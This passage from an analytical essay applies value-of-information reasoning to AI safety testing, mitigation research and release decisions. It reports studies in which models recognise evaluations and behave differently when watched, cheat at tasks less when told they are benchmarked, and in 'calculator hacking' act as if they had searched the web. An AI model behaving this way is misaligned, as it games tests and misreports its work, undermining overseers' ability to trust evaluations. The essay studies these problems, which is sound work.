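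But this arithmetic assumes that the trials resemble real use. Old conversations may never involve something that only the new model can do, in which case 30 million of them are no more informative about it than one. Testers can usually find rare failures faster by searching for them directly, but a failure that an expert provokes on purpose doesn't show how often ordinary users will encounter it. As a compromise, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for the oversampling.

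### Models that recognise a test

The rule of three also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a trial as in use. There is now a lot of evidence that models can tell a trial from real use.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting, the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Williams and colleagues found a starker difference with GPT-5.2, which classified 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

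Both studies asked the model directly, so they measure whether it *can* recognise a test. Whether models act on this is harder to establish, and the findings are mixed:

- Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.
- A talk published by the research group FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, discusses an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model remarked less often that it was in a test and misbehaved more.
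- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found little effect on behaviour when reasoning models stated that they were being tested. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

The answer may also be changing from one model to the next. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick and admittedly tentative experiment in which models could cheat at a task, with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

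The same proportional drop in the test's detection rate would take it from 80% to about 16%, below the 19% threshold. The test would then be worth nothing, and a developer who kept trusting it would be about $5m worse off than one who ignored it. This is only an illustration, since the rate at which one model cheats in one environment is a different measure from the share of dangerous models that a test catches.

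Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares the decisions AI agents made in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, when they met a warning, restriction or obstacle in the middle of a long task. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong idea of the test's purpose. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions.

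A test is worth less if it makes safe models look dangerous. If the false alarm rate rose from 10% to 30% while detection stayed at 80%, the test's value would fall from $122m to $46m. It would reach zero at a false alarm rate of about 42%.

Repetition doesn't help much with either fault, because the errors are no longer independent. Suppose that one dangerous model in five behaves perfectly whenever it is tested. Running the same kind of test a thousand times could remove the false alarms, but it would never catch that fifth model. Even perfect knowledge of how models behave in tests would then be worth only $160m. That is a tighter ceiling on the value of all such tests than $200m, and a developer who knows roughly how many dangerous models could pass them this way would do better to use it.

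The better remedy is to make tests look like real use, and the simulated conversations have done this well. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of them as tests, almost the same share as for real traffic. They have been less consistent as forecasts. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across OpenAI's releases. Where the frequency changed by at least half and a comparison was possible, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, against 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4 it was no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

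That 21-fold error would be harmless if both rates led to the same decision, but very harmful if the break-even point lay between them. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which engineers can probably reduce.

No single method covers all of this, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes what fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits can and cannot reveal. Testers also learn a lot from models' written reasoning, but the UK's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that this reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how models behave.

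### Abilities that testers fail to bring out

A test can also miss a dangerous ability because the testers didn't try hard enough. A model that fails a task when asked once, without tools, may succeed with better instructions, more time or several attempts. Researchers call this difference the elicitation gap. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a statement about what a model can do is really a statement about "a testing configuration" unless it explains how the testers drew out the ability.

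McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured part of this gap at AISI. They tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and let the models use far more tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) than published tests usually allow. The models could also submit answers repeatedly, and made five separate attempts at each task under each set of conditions.

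| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Extended limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1m | 10m | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5m | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3m | 10m | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16m | 30m | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10m | 0.3 |

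The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and FrontierMath contributed only 12 tasks. Still, the results in medicine were strikingly different. HealthBench's usual limit was also small, but a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference. It would have been hard to guess in advance which tests had limits too low for the models to perform at their best.

The most worrying result concerns cybersecurity, where a missed ability could do real harm. McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on 71 hacking exercises, and all ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. We therefore can't tell from these runs where the scores would have levelled off, and a well-funded attacker might continue past that limit.

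McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a fixed budget understates models' abilities more as they improve. The detection rate of a test repeated every year could therefore fall even if the test stayed the same. If the rate fell from 80% to 60%, the test's value in the example would drop from $122m to $82m. Spending another $10m on computing to restore the rate would recover that $40m.

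More computing power can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models can get a multiple-choice question right by using a shortcut, and that some error-prone models have scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones.

### Valuing each pilot separately

In a framework published in November 2026, Srivastava applies this distinction between the ceiling and the value of a real test to companies deciding which AI systems to try out. The EVPI serves only as an upper bound, and each experiment a company might run needs its own EVSI. All the numbers are invented, as they are in the release decision, but they illustrate how much the gap between the two can vary.

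In one case, a company wants to know how reliably its controls stop unsafe actions before it expands a system that would bring in $1.5m. Perfect information would be worth $1,139,964. An experiment with 59 planted unsafe requests is worth $364,648, about a third as much. The gap is far narrower for some of the framework's other candidates, including two systems for handling customer refunds.

| Proposed experiment | Cost | EVPI | EVSI | Recommendation |
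|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live pilot of an assistant that recommends refunds | $80,000 | $157,211 | $151,051 | Fund |
| Live pilot of a knowledge assistant | $70,000 | $227,354 | $226,455 | Fund |
| Live pilot of a system that issues refunds by itself | $200,000 | $88,629 | $86,105 | Do not fund |
| Trial run of the same system without issuing refunds | $15,000 | not given | $0 for value | Run only for information about risk |

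The ceiling rules out the $200,000 pilot, since even perfect information would be worth less than half its cost. The EVPI exceeds the cost of each of the two pilots above it, so whether they are worth funding depends on the EVSI. In Srivastava's simulation, the knowledge assistant worked well and attracted plenty of users but lost about $160,000 a year. The pilot was meant to reveal such a loss before the company expanded the assistant.

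Srivastava calls the $15,000 trial a shadow run, in which the system decides on each refund but nobody carries out its decision. The company can count the system's mistakes but learns nothing about how much money the system would save. The run's information about value is therefore worth zero, however many refunds the system processes. Srivastava still allows the run because the system's error rate could help the company decide whether to permit a later pilot in which a person approves each refund. The framework does not put a figure on that benefit.

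It probably should, because the zero comes from the choice of decision, not from a defect in the shadow run. Like the shadow run, most safety tests count failures and don't measure revenue. They are worth up to $200m in the release decision only because the table includes the $4bn loss a failure would cause. A developer that valued its tests by what it learned from them about sales would find nearly all of its safety tests worth nothing.

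## Research that makes a model safer instead of measuring it

Even a perfect test doesn't make a dangerous model safer. The developer can avoid the $4bn loss by withholding the model, but then earns nothing from it. Research that made the model safe would avoid the same loss and also let the developer earn $400m from the release.

Decision analysts calculate the value of perfect information about an uncertain state separately from the value of control, which is the most that a decision-maker should pay to choose that state.

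In *Decision Analysis for the Professional*, McNamee and Celona (2008) calculate both for Positronics, an example company bidding for a contract without knowing what the work will cost.

| Cost of the work | Chance | Expected profit from the best bid at that cost |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 25% | $195,000 |
| $400,000 | 50% | $65,000 |
| $600,000 | 25% | $15,000 |

If Positronics bids without knowing the cost, its best bid has an expected profit of $65,000. With a clairvoyant it would average $85,000 across the three rows, so the information is worth $20,000. A wizard who could set the cost at $200,000 would raise the profit to $195,000, so that control is worth $130,000. McNamee and Celona treat $20,000 as the most Positronics should spend on a prototype that helps it estimate the cost, and $130,000 as the most it should spend on keeping the cost down.

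The value of control is never less than the value of perfect information. Ezawa (2013), in *Value of Evidence on Influence Diagrams*, calculates how much the decision-maker would gain in each possible state. The value of perfect information is the average of these gains, and the value of control is the largest.

In the release decision, a complete fix guarantees a safe model and so raises the developer's expected payoff from $180m to $400m. The fix is therefore worth $220m, which is $20m more than the EVPI of $200m. The difference comes from the 5% of cases in which the clairvoyant would have told the developer not to release, whereas the fix lets it release and earn $400m.

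| Chance of danger | Best expected payoff now | EVPI | Value of a complete fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $356m (release) | $40m | $44m |
| 5% | $180m (release) | $200m | $220m |
| 50% | $0 (withhold) | $200m | $400m |
| 90% | $0 (withhold) | $40m | $400m |

The gap between the last two columns is always the chance of danger multiplied by $400m. At 1% or 5%, a developer that mistakenly applied the ceiling to all its safety research would do little harm, because a fix is worth only a tenth more than the EVPI. The mistake is serious at 90%, where the developer is already withholding the model and is probably right to. A perfect test is then worth only $40m but a fix is worth $400m, so a $40m cap on all safety research would rule out a $100m project to develop the fix.

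The ceiling is therefore most misleading for models that a developer already believes to be dangerous. For example, after GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on its alignment tests, another test confirming the result would presumably have been worth much less to OpenAI than a way to fix the model.

### Partial fixes and side effects

In practice, fixes are rarely complete. *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations* (Matheson and Matheson, 2005) treats information and control as two kinds of intervention, each of which changes the structure of the original decision problem. It describes an intervention by its purity and its quality. Quality is a number from 0 to 1 that lets analysts compare imperfect interventions across problems with very different stakes. It is worth measuring partly because a perfect intervention can be very valuable when a slightly imperfect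 one is worth little.

This can easily happen in the release decision. McNamee and Celona value imperfect control by putting the new probabilities into the same calculation. If safety training halved the chance of danger from 5% to 2.5%, the expected value of releasing would rise from $180m to $290m, so the training would be worth $110m. But halving the chance from 90% to 45% would be worth nothing, because the developer would still withhold the model. The training would be worth something only if it brought the chance below 9.1%, which means removing about nine-tenths of the danger. A developer that looked only at the $400m value of a complete fix could waste a lot of money on training that halved the danger.

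In *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, Shachter and Heckerman call an intervention pure if it affects everything else only through the thing it is aimed at. They illustrate an impure intervention with a horror story in which a man wishes on a monkey's paw for wealth and gets it through the death of his son. Their more ordinary example is a software upgrade that fixes old bugs and introduces new ones.

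Safety training can have side effects too, such as making a model refuse harmless requests. Suppose a fix removed all the danger but annoyed enough customers to cut the developer's earnings from $400m to $300m. The fix would then be worth $120m, less than the EVPI, because the developer would lose $100m every time, including the 95 times in 100 when there was nothing to fix.

Even after the developer has a fix like this, knowing whether the model needs it is worth 0.95 × $100m = $95m. If the fix had no side effects and cost nothing to apply, the developer would use it on every model, and the EVPI would be zero.

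Shachter and Heckerman also describe an intervention that changes the wrong thing. A company would not sell more goods by forcing its sales forecast to read "highest demand". It needs a more accurate forecast, which at best would be as good as a clairvoyant's. A developer that trains a model until it passes a particular safety test may be making the same mistake, since the training may have changed only the test result.

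### How a new option changes the ceiling

Some mitigation research finds a safer way to use the model without changing the model itself. Suppose the developer's researchers invent a filter that blocks the riskiest requests. The developer can then offer a restricted release that earns $300m if the model is safe and loses $200m if it is dangerous.

| | Model is safe (95%) | Model is dangerous (5%) | Expected net benefit |
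|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | +$400m | −$4,000m | $180m |
| Restricted release | +$300m | −$200m | $275m |
| Withhold | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Learn the truth, then choose | +$400m (full release) | $0 (withhold) | $380m |

With the filter, the best choice available today is worth $275m instead of $180m, so the filter is worth $95m. The EVPI falls by the same amount, from $200m to $105m. A developer that knew the truth would never choose the restricted release, because a full release earns more if the model is safe and withholding is better if the model is dangerous. The filter therefore helps only a developer that doesn't know which kind of model it has, and it provides part of the gain that information would have provided.

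*The value of information and the value of awareness* (Quiggin, 2016) proves a similar result about states of the world that a decision-maker has failed to consider. The gain from becoming aware of them and the gain from then learning which one is true add up to a constant. Inventing an option differs from noticing a state, but the two gains in the table also have a fixed total, with $95m for the filter and $105m for the remaining information making up the original $200m.

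An invention can be worth more than the old EVPI only if it beats every existing option in at least one state, as a complete fix does when it makes a dangerous model worth $400m. Even that may not be enough. If the chance of danger is 5%, perfect information already raises the developer's expected payoff to $380m, so only a nearly perfect fix could do better. Some mitigation research is therefore worth no more than the old EVPI, but the developer can't tell which from the EVPI alone.

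The filter also reduces the value of real tests. The test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones was worth $122m when the developer could only release or withhold. With the filter, the developer would give flagged models a restricted release, and the test would add only $47.5m. If another team invented the filter after the developer had set a sensible testing budget, that budget could become far too large.

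New options can also raise the EVPI. Suppose the researchers learn how to repair any dangerous model completely for $300m. That is too expensive to do as a precaution, so the best choice today is still a full release worth $180m. But if the clairvoyant said "dangerous", the developer would pay for the repair and earn $100m instead of nothing. This raises the EVPI from $200m to $205m. If the chance of danger had been one in eleven, however, the same discovery would have lowered the EVPI from $364m to $273m.

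*Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2022) works out when a new option makes every kind of information at least as valuable, whatever the decision-maker believed beforehand. This happens only if the new option replaces no more than one existing option as the best choice. In Whitmeyer's example, a doctor treating an injured hand can put it in a cast or do nothing. Adding surgery, which is best only if the doctor is confident of a displaced fracture, makes information more valuable. Adding gentle exercises can make it less valuable, because they are a reasonable choice when the doctor is unsure, and a little more evidence won't change the treatment. The restricted release is like the exercises. It is the best choice when the chance of danger is between 2.6% and 60%, replacing full release in the lower part of that range and withholding in the upper part. No test result that leaves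 the chance within the range will change the decision.

Hilton (1981), in *The Determinants of Information Value*, found that features of the decision setting have no consistent effect on the value of information, so there is no simpler rule to use. But if options disappear while the research is under way, for example because the developer has signed contracts with customers, the findings can only become less useful. Merkhofer (1977), in *The Value of Information Given Decision Flexibility*, therefore uses the EVPI with all options still open as an upper limit on the value of information when flexibility is reduced.

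### Listing inventions in advance

A defender of the ceiling could object that these examples unfairly leave options out of the original table. Developers usually know which safeguards they might build, so they could list each one as an option from the start and treat its effectiveness as another unknown. Research on safeguards would then be a way of learning the state, and the original proof would apply to it.

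Decision analysts have a standard way of doing this, called Howard canonical form. In McNamee and Celona's example, the analyst replaces a single uncertain cost that depends on what Positronics decides with a separate uncertain cost for each alternative. The company's choice then affects none of the unknowns. For the developer, "Is the model dangerous?" becomes two questions: whether it is dangerous as it stands, and whether it would still be dangerous with the safeguard. Models that respond to the release decision itself need further care.

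Suppose the chance of danger is 90% and the developer has designed a safeguard that costs nothing to add. The safeguard has a 30% chance of making a dangerous model completely safe, and otherwise it does nothing. Releasing the model with the unproven safeguard would be far too risky, so the developer withholds it. With perfect information about both the model and the safeguard, the developer could release safely 37% of the time, either because the model is already safe (10%) or because it is dangerous but the safeguard works (27%). The EVPI is therefore 0.37 × $400m = $148m, compared with $40m in the table, which doesn't include the safeguard.

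The defender is right about this case, and a developer should list every safeguard it can think of before calculating a ceiling. The trouble is that research often produces things that nobody had thought of. An analyst could add a row for "some complete fix that we haven't imagined" and guess the chance that researchers will find it. With a 90% chance of danger, a guess of 5% gives a ceiling of $58m and a guess of 50% gives $220m. It's hard to see what evidence would settle on one of these, so the ceiling would mostly reflect the analyst's optimism about inventions. (Hazards missing from the analysis cause a similar problem.)

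The two kinds of entry also differ in practice. If the clairvoyant says that a known design works, the developer can build it, but if the clairvoyant says only that some unknown fix exists, somebody has to invent that fix before the developer can release the model.

### Tools that both measure and mitigate

Some research, such as Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), is hard to classify because the same discovery can be used both to measure a model and to change it. As a language model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. A persona vector is a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a trait, such as flattering users or making things up.

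*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which applies the idea to games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, shows how one vector can be used both to measure a trait and to change it. To measure the trait, the researchers project the model's average activation at one layer onto the vector, and a higher score indicates more of the trait. To change it, they use the vector to modify the activations at the same layer while the model is writing, with a positive coefficient steering the model towards the trait and a negative one away from it.

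According to *Persona vectors*, Anthropic's researchers can use the vectors to monitor a model's personality after release and to identify training data likely to cause unwanted changes. VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic* reports that the vectors flagged some examples that another language model, acting as a judge, had missed. These uses are all measurement, but the researchers also used the vectors to reduce unwanted traits after training and to prevent them from developing. The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors* explains that the preventive method exposes a model to a controlled dose of a trait such as "evil" during training, somewhat like a vaccine.

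Splitting the budget of a project like this into measurement and mitigation doesn't settle how to apply the ceiling, because there is no natural way to divide the benefits. Suppose a project produced both the 80% test and the fix with the $100m side effect. The test alone would be worth $122m and the fix alone $120m. Together they would be worth $162.5m, because the developer would apply the fix only to flagged models. The test therefore accounts for $122m of the total if the developer counts the test first, but only $42.5m if it counts the fix first.

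It makes more sense to value the whole project at $162.5m and compare that with its total cost. The upper limit is then the $220m value of a complete fix, since no combination of tests and repairs can do better than a guaranteed $400m. Even that limit would be too low if a safer model could be sold to new customers, such as hospitals, and earn more than $400m.

Using the same tool to change a model and to measure it may also weaken the measurement. If a developer steers a model away from a persona vector and then checks the model with the same vector, a low score is partly a direct result of the steering. A separate test of the model's behaviour would probably be better evidence that the fix had worked.

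### How much a country should spend on mitigation

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates what mitigation is worth to a whole society. Jones assumes that AI will be developed and that it carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. People divide their income, y, between consumption, c, and spending on mitigation, x, so as to maximise:

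u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the benefit of consuming now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction, which falls as spending rises, and V is the value of the rest of people's lives, discounted by β. At the best level of spending, the last dollar spent on mitigation does as much good as the last dollar of consumption. Jones rearranges this condition into a formula for s, the share of GDP to spend:

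s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

The first factor, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second is the remaining risk, and the third, v, is the value of a person's future life measured in years of consumption. Jones suggests cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180, which multiply to 1.8%. This rough calculation would justify spending about that share of GDP every year.

The full model assumes that extra spending becomes less and less effective, and that some of the risk can't be removed at any price.

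| Assumption | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction with no mitigation | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of this risk that spending could remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk eliminated by spending one year's GDP | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10m | $5m to $15m |
| Years until the risk is realised | 10 | 5 to 20 |

With the baseline values, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This puts no value on future generations. Counting one future generation the size of today's population raises the best spending level to 29.5% of GDP a year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the table. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, in which the risk was very low or spending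 did little to reduce it.

One per cent of American GDP is more than $310bn a year. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That seems a fair conclusion from the model, but the weakest input is how effectively spending reduces risk, and the ranges used for it are assumptions. If spending a year's GDP eliminated a tenth of the removable risk instead of half, and the other baseline values stayed the same, the best amount to spend would be zero.

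Jones's calculation can't replace the EVPI, which takes the risk as given and measures the value of learning whether the catastrophe is coming. In Jones's baseline model, everybody knows that the risk is 1%, and the money changes that number. No research in the model reveals whether the catastrophe is coming, and there is no choice about whether to develop AI that such a discovery could inform.

The simulations come closer to an EVPI. Each one finds the best spending for a society that already knows how large the risk is and how well mitigation works, as the left-hand term of the EVPI formula requires. The 8.1% is therefore an average of what these informed societies would spend, and the best share for a single society without that knowledge could differ. To calculate what the knowledge is worth, an analyst would have to take the average welfare of the informed societies and subtract the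 average welfare that the best single share would produce across all the runs.

Jones's reasoning also applies to the release decision. Suppose mitigation spending reduces the 5% chance of danger at a steadily diminishing rate, with the first $50m removing 63% of it and each further $50m removing 63% of what is left. The developer should then spend about $74m, which would cut the chance of danger to 1.1%. If each 63% reduction cost $250m instead, the developer should spend nothing, because even the first dollar would return only 88 cents. The EVPI before any mitigation is $200m in both cases.

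## Wrong probabilities and hazards nobody listed

Mitigation lowers the chance that a model is dangerous, but the developer's initial estimate of that chance may also be wrong. The $200m ceiling assumes a 5% chance. A developer that estimated 1% for the same model, with the same payoffs, would get a ceiling of $40m.

The last column of this table gives the value of the test described earlier, which flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones.

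| Chance of danger | Best choice without research | Ceiling | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Release | $4m | $0 |
| 1% | Release | $40m | $0 |
| 5% | Release | $200m | $122m |
| 1 in 11 | Either | $364m | $255m |
| 30% | Withhold | $280m | $12m |

The ceiling rises in proportion to the chance of danger until that chance reaches 1 in 11, where releasing and withholding the model are equally good. Above that, the developer withholds the model, and the ceiling falls as danger becomes more likely.

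The value of the test depends even more on the developer's prior probability that the model is dangerous. If that probability is 1%, a flag would raise it only to 7.5%, and the developer would release the model anyway. Below about 1.2%, the test cannot change the decision, so it is worth nothing. At 30%, the ceiling is higher than at 5%, but the test is worth only a tenth as much, because a model that passes still has an 8.7% chance of being dangerous and is barely worth releasing.

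This makes the ceiling circular. The developer wants research because its probability may be wrong, but it uses that probability to decide how much research to buy. If it is wrongly confident that the model is safe, it sets a low ceiling, does little testing and finds little evidence that it is wrong. The proof doesn't prevent this, because it shows only that no study can be worth more than the ceiling according to the developer's own probabilities. If the evidence supports 5%, a developer that uses 1% has turned down a test worth $122m and has no way of noticing. The developer also has a commercial reason to be confident, since a low probability supports releasing the model early and spending little on testing.

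A developer can partly correct for this by estimating how likely it is to be mistaken. Suppose it has a good argument that the chance of danger is 1%, but thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the argument is flawed, in which case it would put the chance of danger at 30%. Its overall probability is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%, and the ceiling is $156m. More than three-quarters of that comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, and the one-in-ten estimate is also a judgement.

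### How wrong beliefs about AI have been

Recent forecasts of AI progress suggest that one in ten may be a low allowance for error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, but only slightly.

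Todd's own forecasts of AI progress were faster than most, but still too slow. In 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score reached 94% by September 2026. The largest miss was also in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, but reports that AI seems to have done it in September 2026.

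That 7% isn't far from the 5% in the release decision. One such surprise doesn't show that the estimate was unreasonable, since about one in 14 events given a 7% probability should happen. A better reason for doubt is that the errors mostly went the same way. In three of Todd's five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within the stated interval, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. This was partly because it was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the faster trend and the older one.

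Some forecasts have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against an actual 40.7%, and that most of the others were fairly close. The exception was Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. That forecast probably mattered most for a developer worried about misuse.

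None of these forecasts was about danger itself, and a more capable model isn't necessarily more dangerous, because safeguards may improve too. But the ceiling may depend directly on a forecast of what a model can do. In an earlier version of the example, the 5% came from multiplying a 25% chance that the model has a hazardous ability by a 20% chance that its safeguards fail. If the developer should have put the chance of a hazardous ability at 60%, the chance of danger is 12%, the ceiling is $352m, and the developer should withhold the model instead of releasing it.

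### Using a range of probabilities

When the evidence doesn't support a single probability, a developer can use every probability the evidence allows. Iskandar calls such a collection of probability distributions a credal set, and proposes reporting the lowest and highest EVPI across it.

Suppose the developer's advisers agree only that the chance of danger is between 1% and 30%. The ceiling is $40m at 1% and $280m at 30%, but calculating it only at those two points would miss its highest value, $364m, which occurs at 1 in 11. The ceiling peaks inside the range because the EVPI is the smallest expected regret. If p is the chance of danger, the expected regret of releasing is $4,000m × p, which rises with p, while the expected regret of withholding is $400m × (1 − p), which falls. The smaller of the two therefore rises until they are equal and then falls.

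A curve with this shape is concave, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it never passes above it. Iskandar proves that the EVPI is concave for any number of options and states. The EVPI is the smallest of the options' expected regrets. Each option's expected regret changes linearly as one distribution blends into another, and the minimum of several linear functions is always concave. The lowest EVPI is therefore at one of the extreme distributions, so an analyst can find it by checking those. The highest may be anywhere between them, and finding it requires solving a small optimisation problem.

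Concavity also affects how a developer should combine opinions. If one adviser puts the chance of danger at 1% and another at 30%, the average of their ceilings is $160m. But a developer that trusts them equally should put the chance at 15.5%, which gives a ceiling of $338m. Averaging the ceilings leaves out the value of finding out which adviser is right, which is $178m.

Iskandar's applied example is a choice between standard care for chemotherapy side effects and a treatment that makes them less likely to put patients in hospital. The analysis uses three estimates of the treatment's effect, two of the patients' initial risk and two of the risk of dying in hospital, which combine into 12 candidate distributions.

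| Distribution | Better choice | EVPI per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case | New treatment | £329 |
| Lowest of the 12 | New treatment | £84 |
| Highest of the 12 | Standard care, by a very small margin | £349 |
| Mixture of two of the 12, weighted 37% and 63% | Tie | £514 |

An analyst who checked only the 12 candidates would have put the upper end at £349, about a third too low. The true maximum is at a mixture that makes the two choices equally good, just as the maximum in the release decision is at the break-even probability.

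The £514 is relevant only if mixtures make sense. Iskandar notes that an analyst who treats the 12 candidates as separate scenarios should report £349 instead. Mixtures seem hard for an AI developer to avoid. If it thinks one of its two advisers is right but doesn't know which, any weights it gives them produce a probability between 1% and 30%. Weights of about 72% on the first adviser and 28% on the second produce a probability of 1 in 11.

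A funder can still use such a wide range by comparing it, as Iskandar does, with a threshold, the value per patient that would make the research worthwhile. At a threshold of £50, which is below the whole range, or £800, which is above it, the answer doesn't depend on which distribution is right. At £250 it does, and an analyst who used only the reference case would approve the research without seeing that other defensible distributions would lead to rejecting it. In the release decision, the range runs from $40m to $364m. The ceiling rules out a $400m programme for every probability from 1% to 30%, but whether it rules out a $150m programme depends on which probability is right.

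Iskandar also derives a limit on how quickly the EVPI can change as the probabilities change. In the release decision, the limit is $40m per percentage point, which is exactly the rate at which the ceiling rises as the probability goes from 1% to 5%. The limit increases with the size of the loss. If a dangerous model would cost $40bn instead of $4bn, an error of a tenth of a percentage point could change the ceiling by $40m. To calculate the ceiling for a rare catastrophe, a developer would need to know the probability far more precisely than anyone can.

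Real tests are harder to handle, because their value is not always concave. Iskandar constructs a small case in which partial information is worth nothing under either of two distributions but has a positive value under mixtures of them. The 80% test can behave the same way, so two advisers can agree that it is worthless even when their disagreement is the best reason to run it. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of danger at 1% and the other at 35%. Both consider the test worthless, because the first would have the developer release the model whatever the result, and the second would have it withhold the model. But a developer that gives the first adviser about three-quarters of the weight puts the chance at roughly 1 in 11, where the test is worth about $255m.

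The range also has to be wide enough to contain the truth. Forecasters who tend to err in the same direction can agree closely and all be wrong, so the spread of their opinions may be much narrower than the real uncertainty.

### Planning for the worst case

Releasing is better in one part of the range of probabilities and withholding is better in the other, so the developer also needs a rule for choosing between them. One such rule is the cautious one mentioned earlier, which judges each option by its least favourable distribution. Iskandar shows that perfect information can be worth more to someone who follows this rule than the EVPI under any single distribution.

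The proof uses a game in which a player guesses which of two states is true, gaining 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. With perfect information, the player always gains 1. A player who thinks the two states equally likely expects to gain nothing by guessing, so perfect information is worth 1. It is worth less to a player who thinks one state more likely. If x is the probability the player gives the first state, the EVPI is 1 − |2x − 1|, which is never more than 1.

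Now suppose that the player can't rule out any value of x and judges each option by its worst case. Each guess is certain to lose for some value of x, so the best payoff the player can guarantee is −1. Perfect information raises it to 1 and is therefore worth 2. No single distribution gives this answer, because the distribution that is worst for one guess is best for the other.

The gap disappears if the player can toss a fair coin. Guessing by coin has an expected payoff of 0 in both states, so the guaranteed payoff without information rises from −1 to 0, and perfect information is worth 1. Iskandar shows that the value cannot exceed the highest single-distribution EVPI if the decision-maker can randomise freely, but leaves this out of the main analysis because health services often cannot assign treatments at random. A developer could not reasonably decide a release by coin toss either.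 Releasing the model to a random half of its customers would have a similar effect if that halved both the gains and the losses, but it would not halve the risk of a catastrophe that a single malicious user could cause.

The gap doesn't arise in the release decision, because withholding the model earns nothing whatever the chance of danger. A cautious developer that believed the chance was between 1% and 30% would withhold it, since releasing it would lose $920m on average at 30%. With perfect information the developer could expect to earn at least $280m, so that would be its ceiling.

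A wider range lowers this ceiling. If the developer couldn't rule out a 90% chance of danger, perfect information would be worth only $40m. If it couldn't rule out a 100% chance, the information would be worth nothing, because in the worst case the clairvoyant would only confirm the decision to withhold the model. Extreme caution can therefore produce a ceiling as low as extreme confidence does. Extreme caution is a much safer mistake because the model stays unreleased, but if the model was safe, the developer may never find out.

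### Mistakes in the calculation itself

A developer can have reasonable probabilities and still combine them wrongly. Health economists call this structural uncertainty. Bojke, Claxton and Palmer warn in *Defining and characterising structural uncertainty in decision analytic models* (2006) that an inappropriate model structure can invalidate estimates of whether a treatment is worth its cost and of the value of further research.

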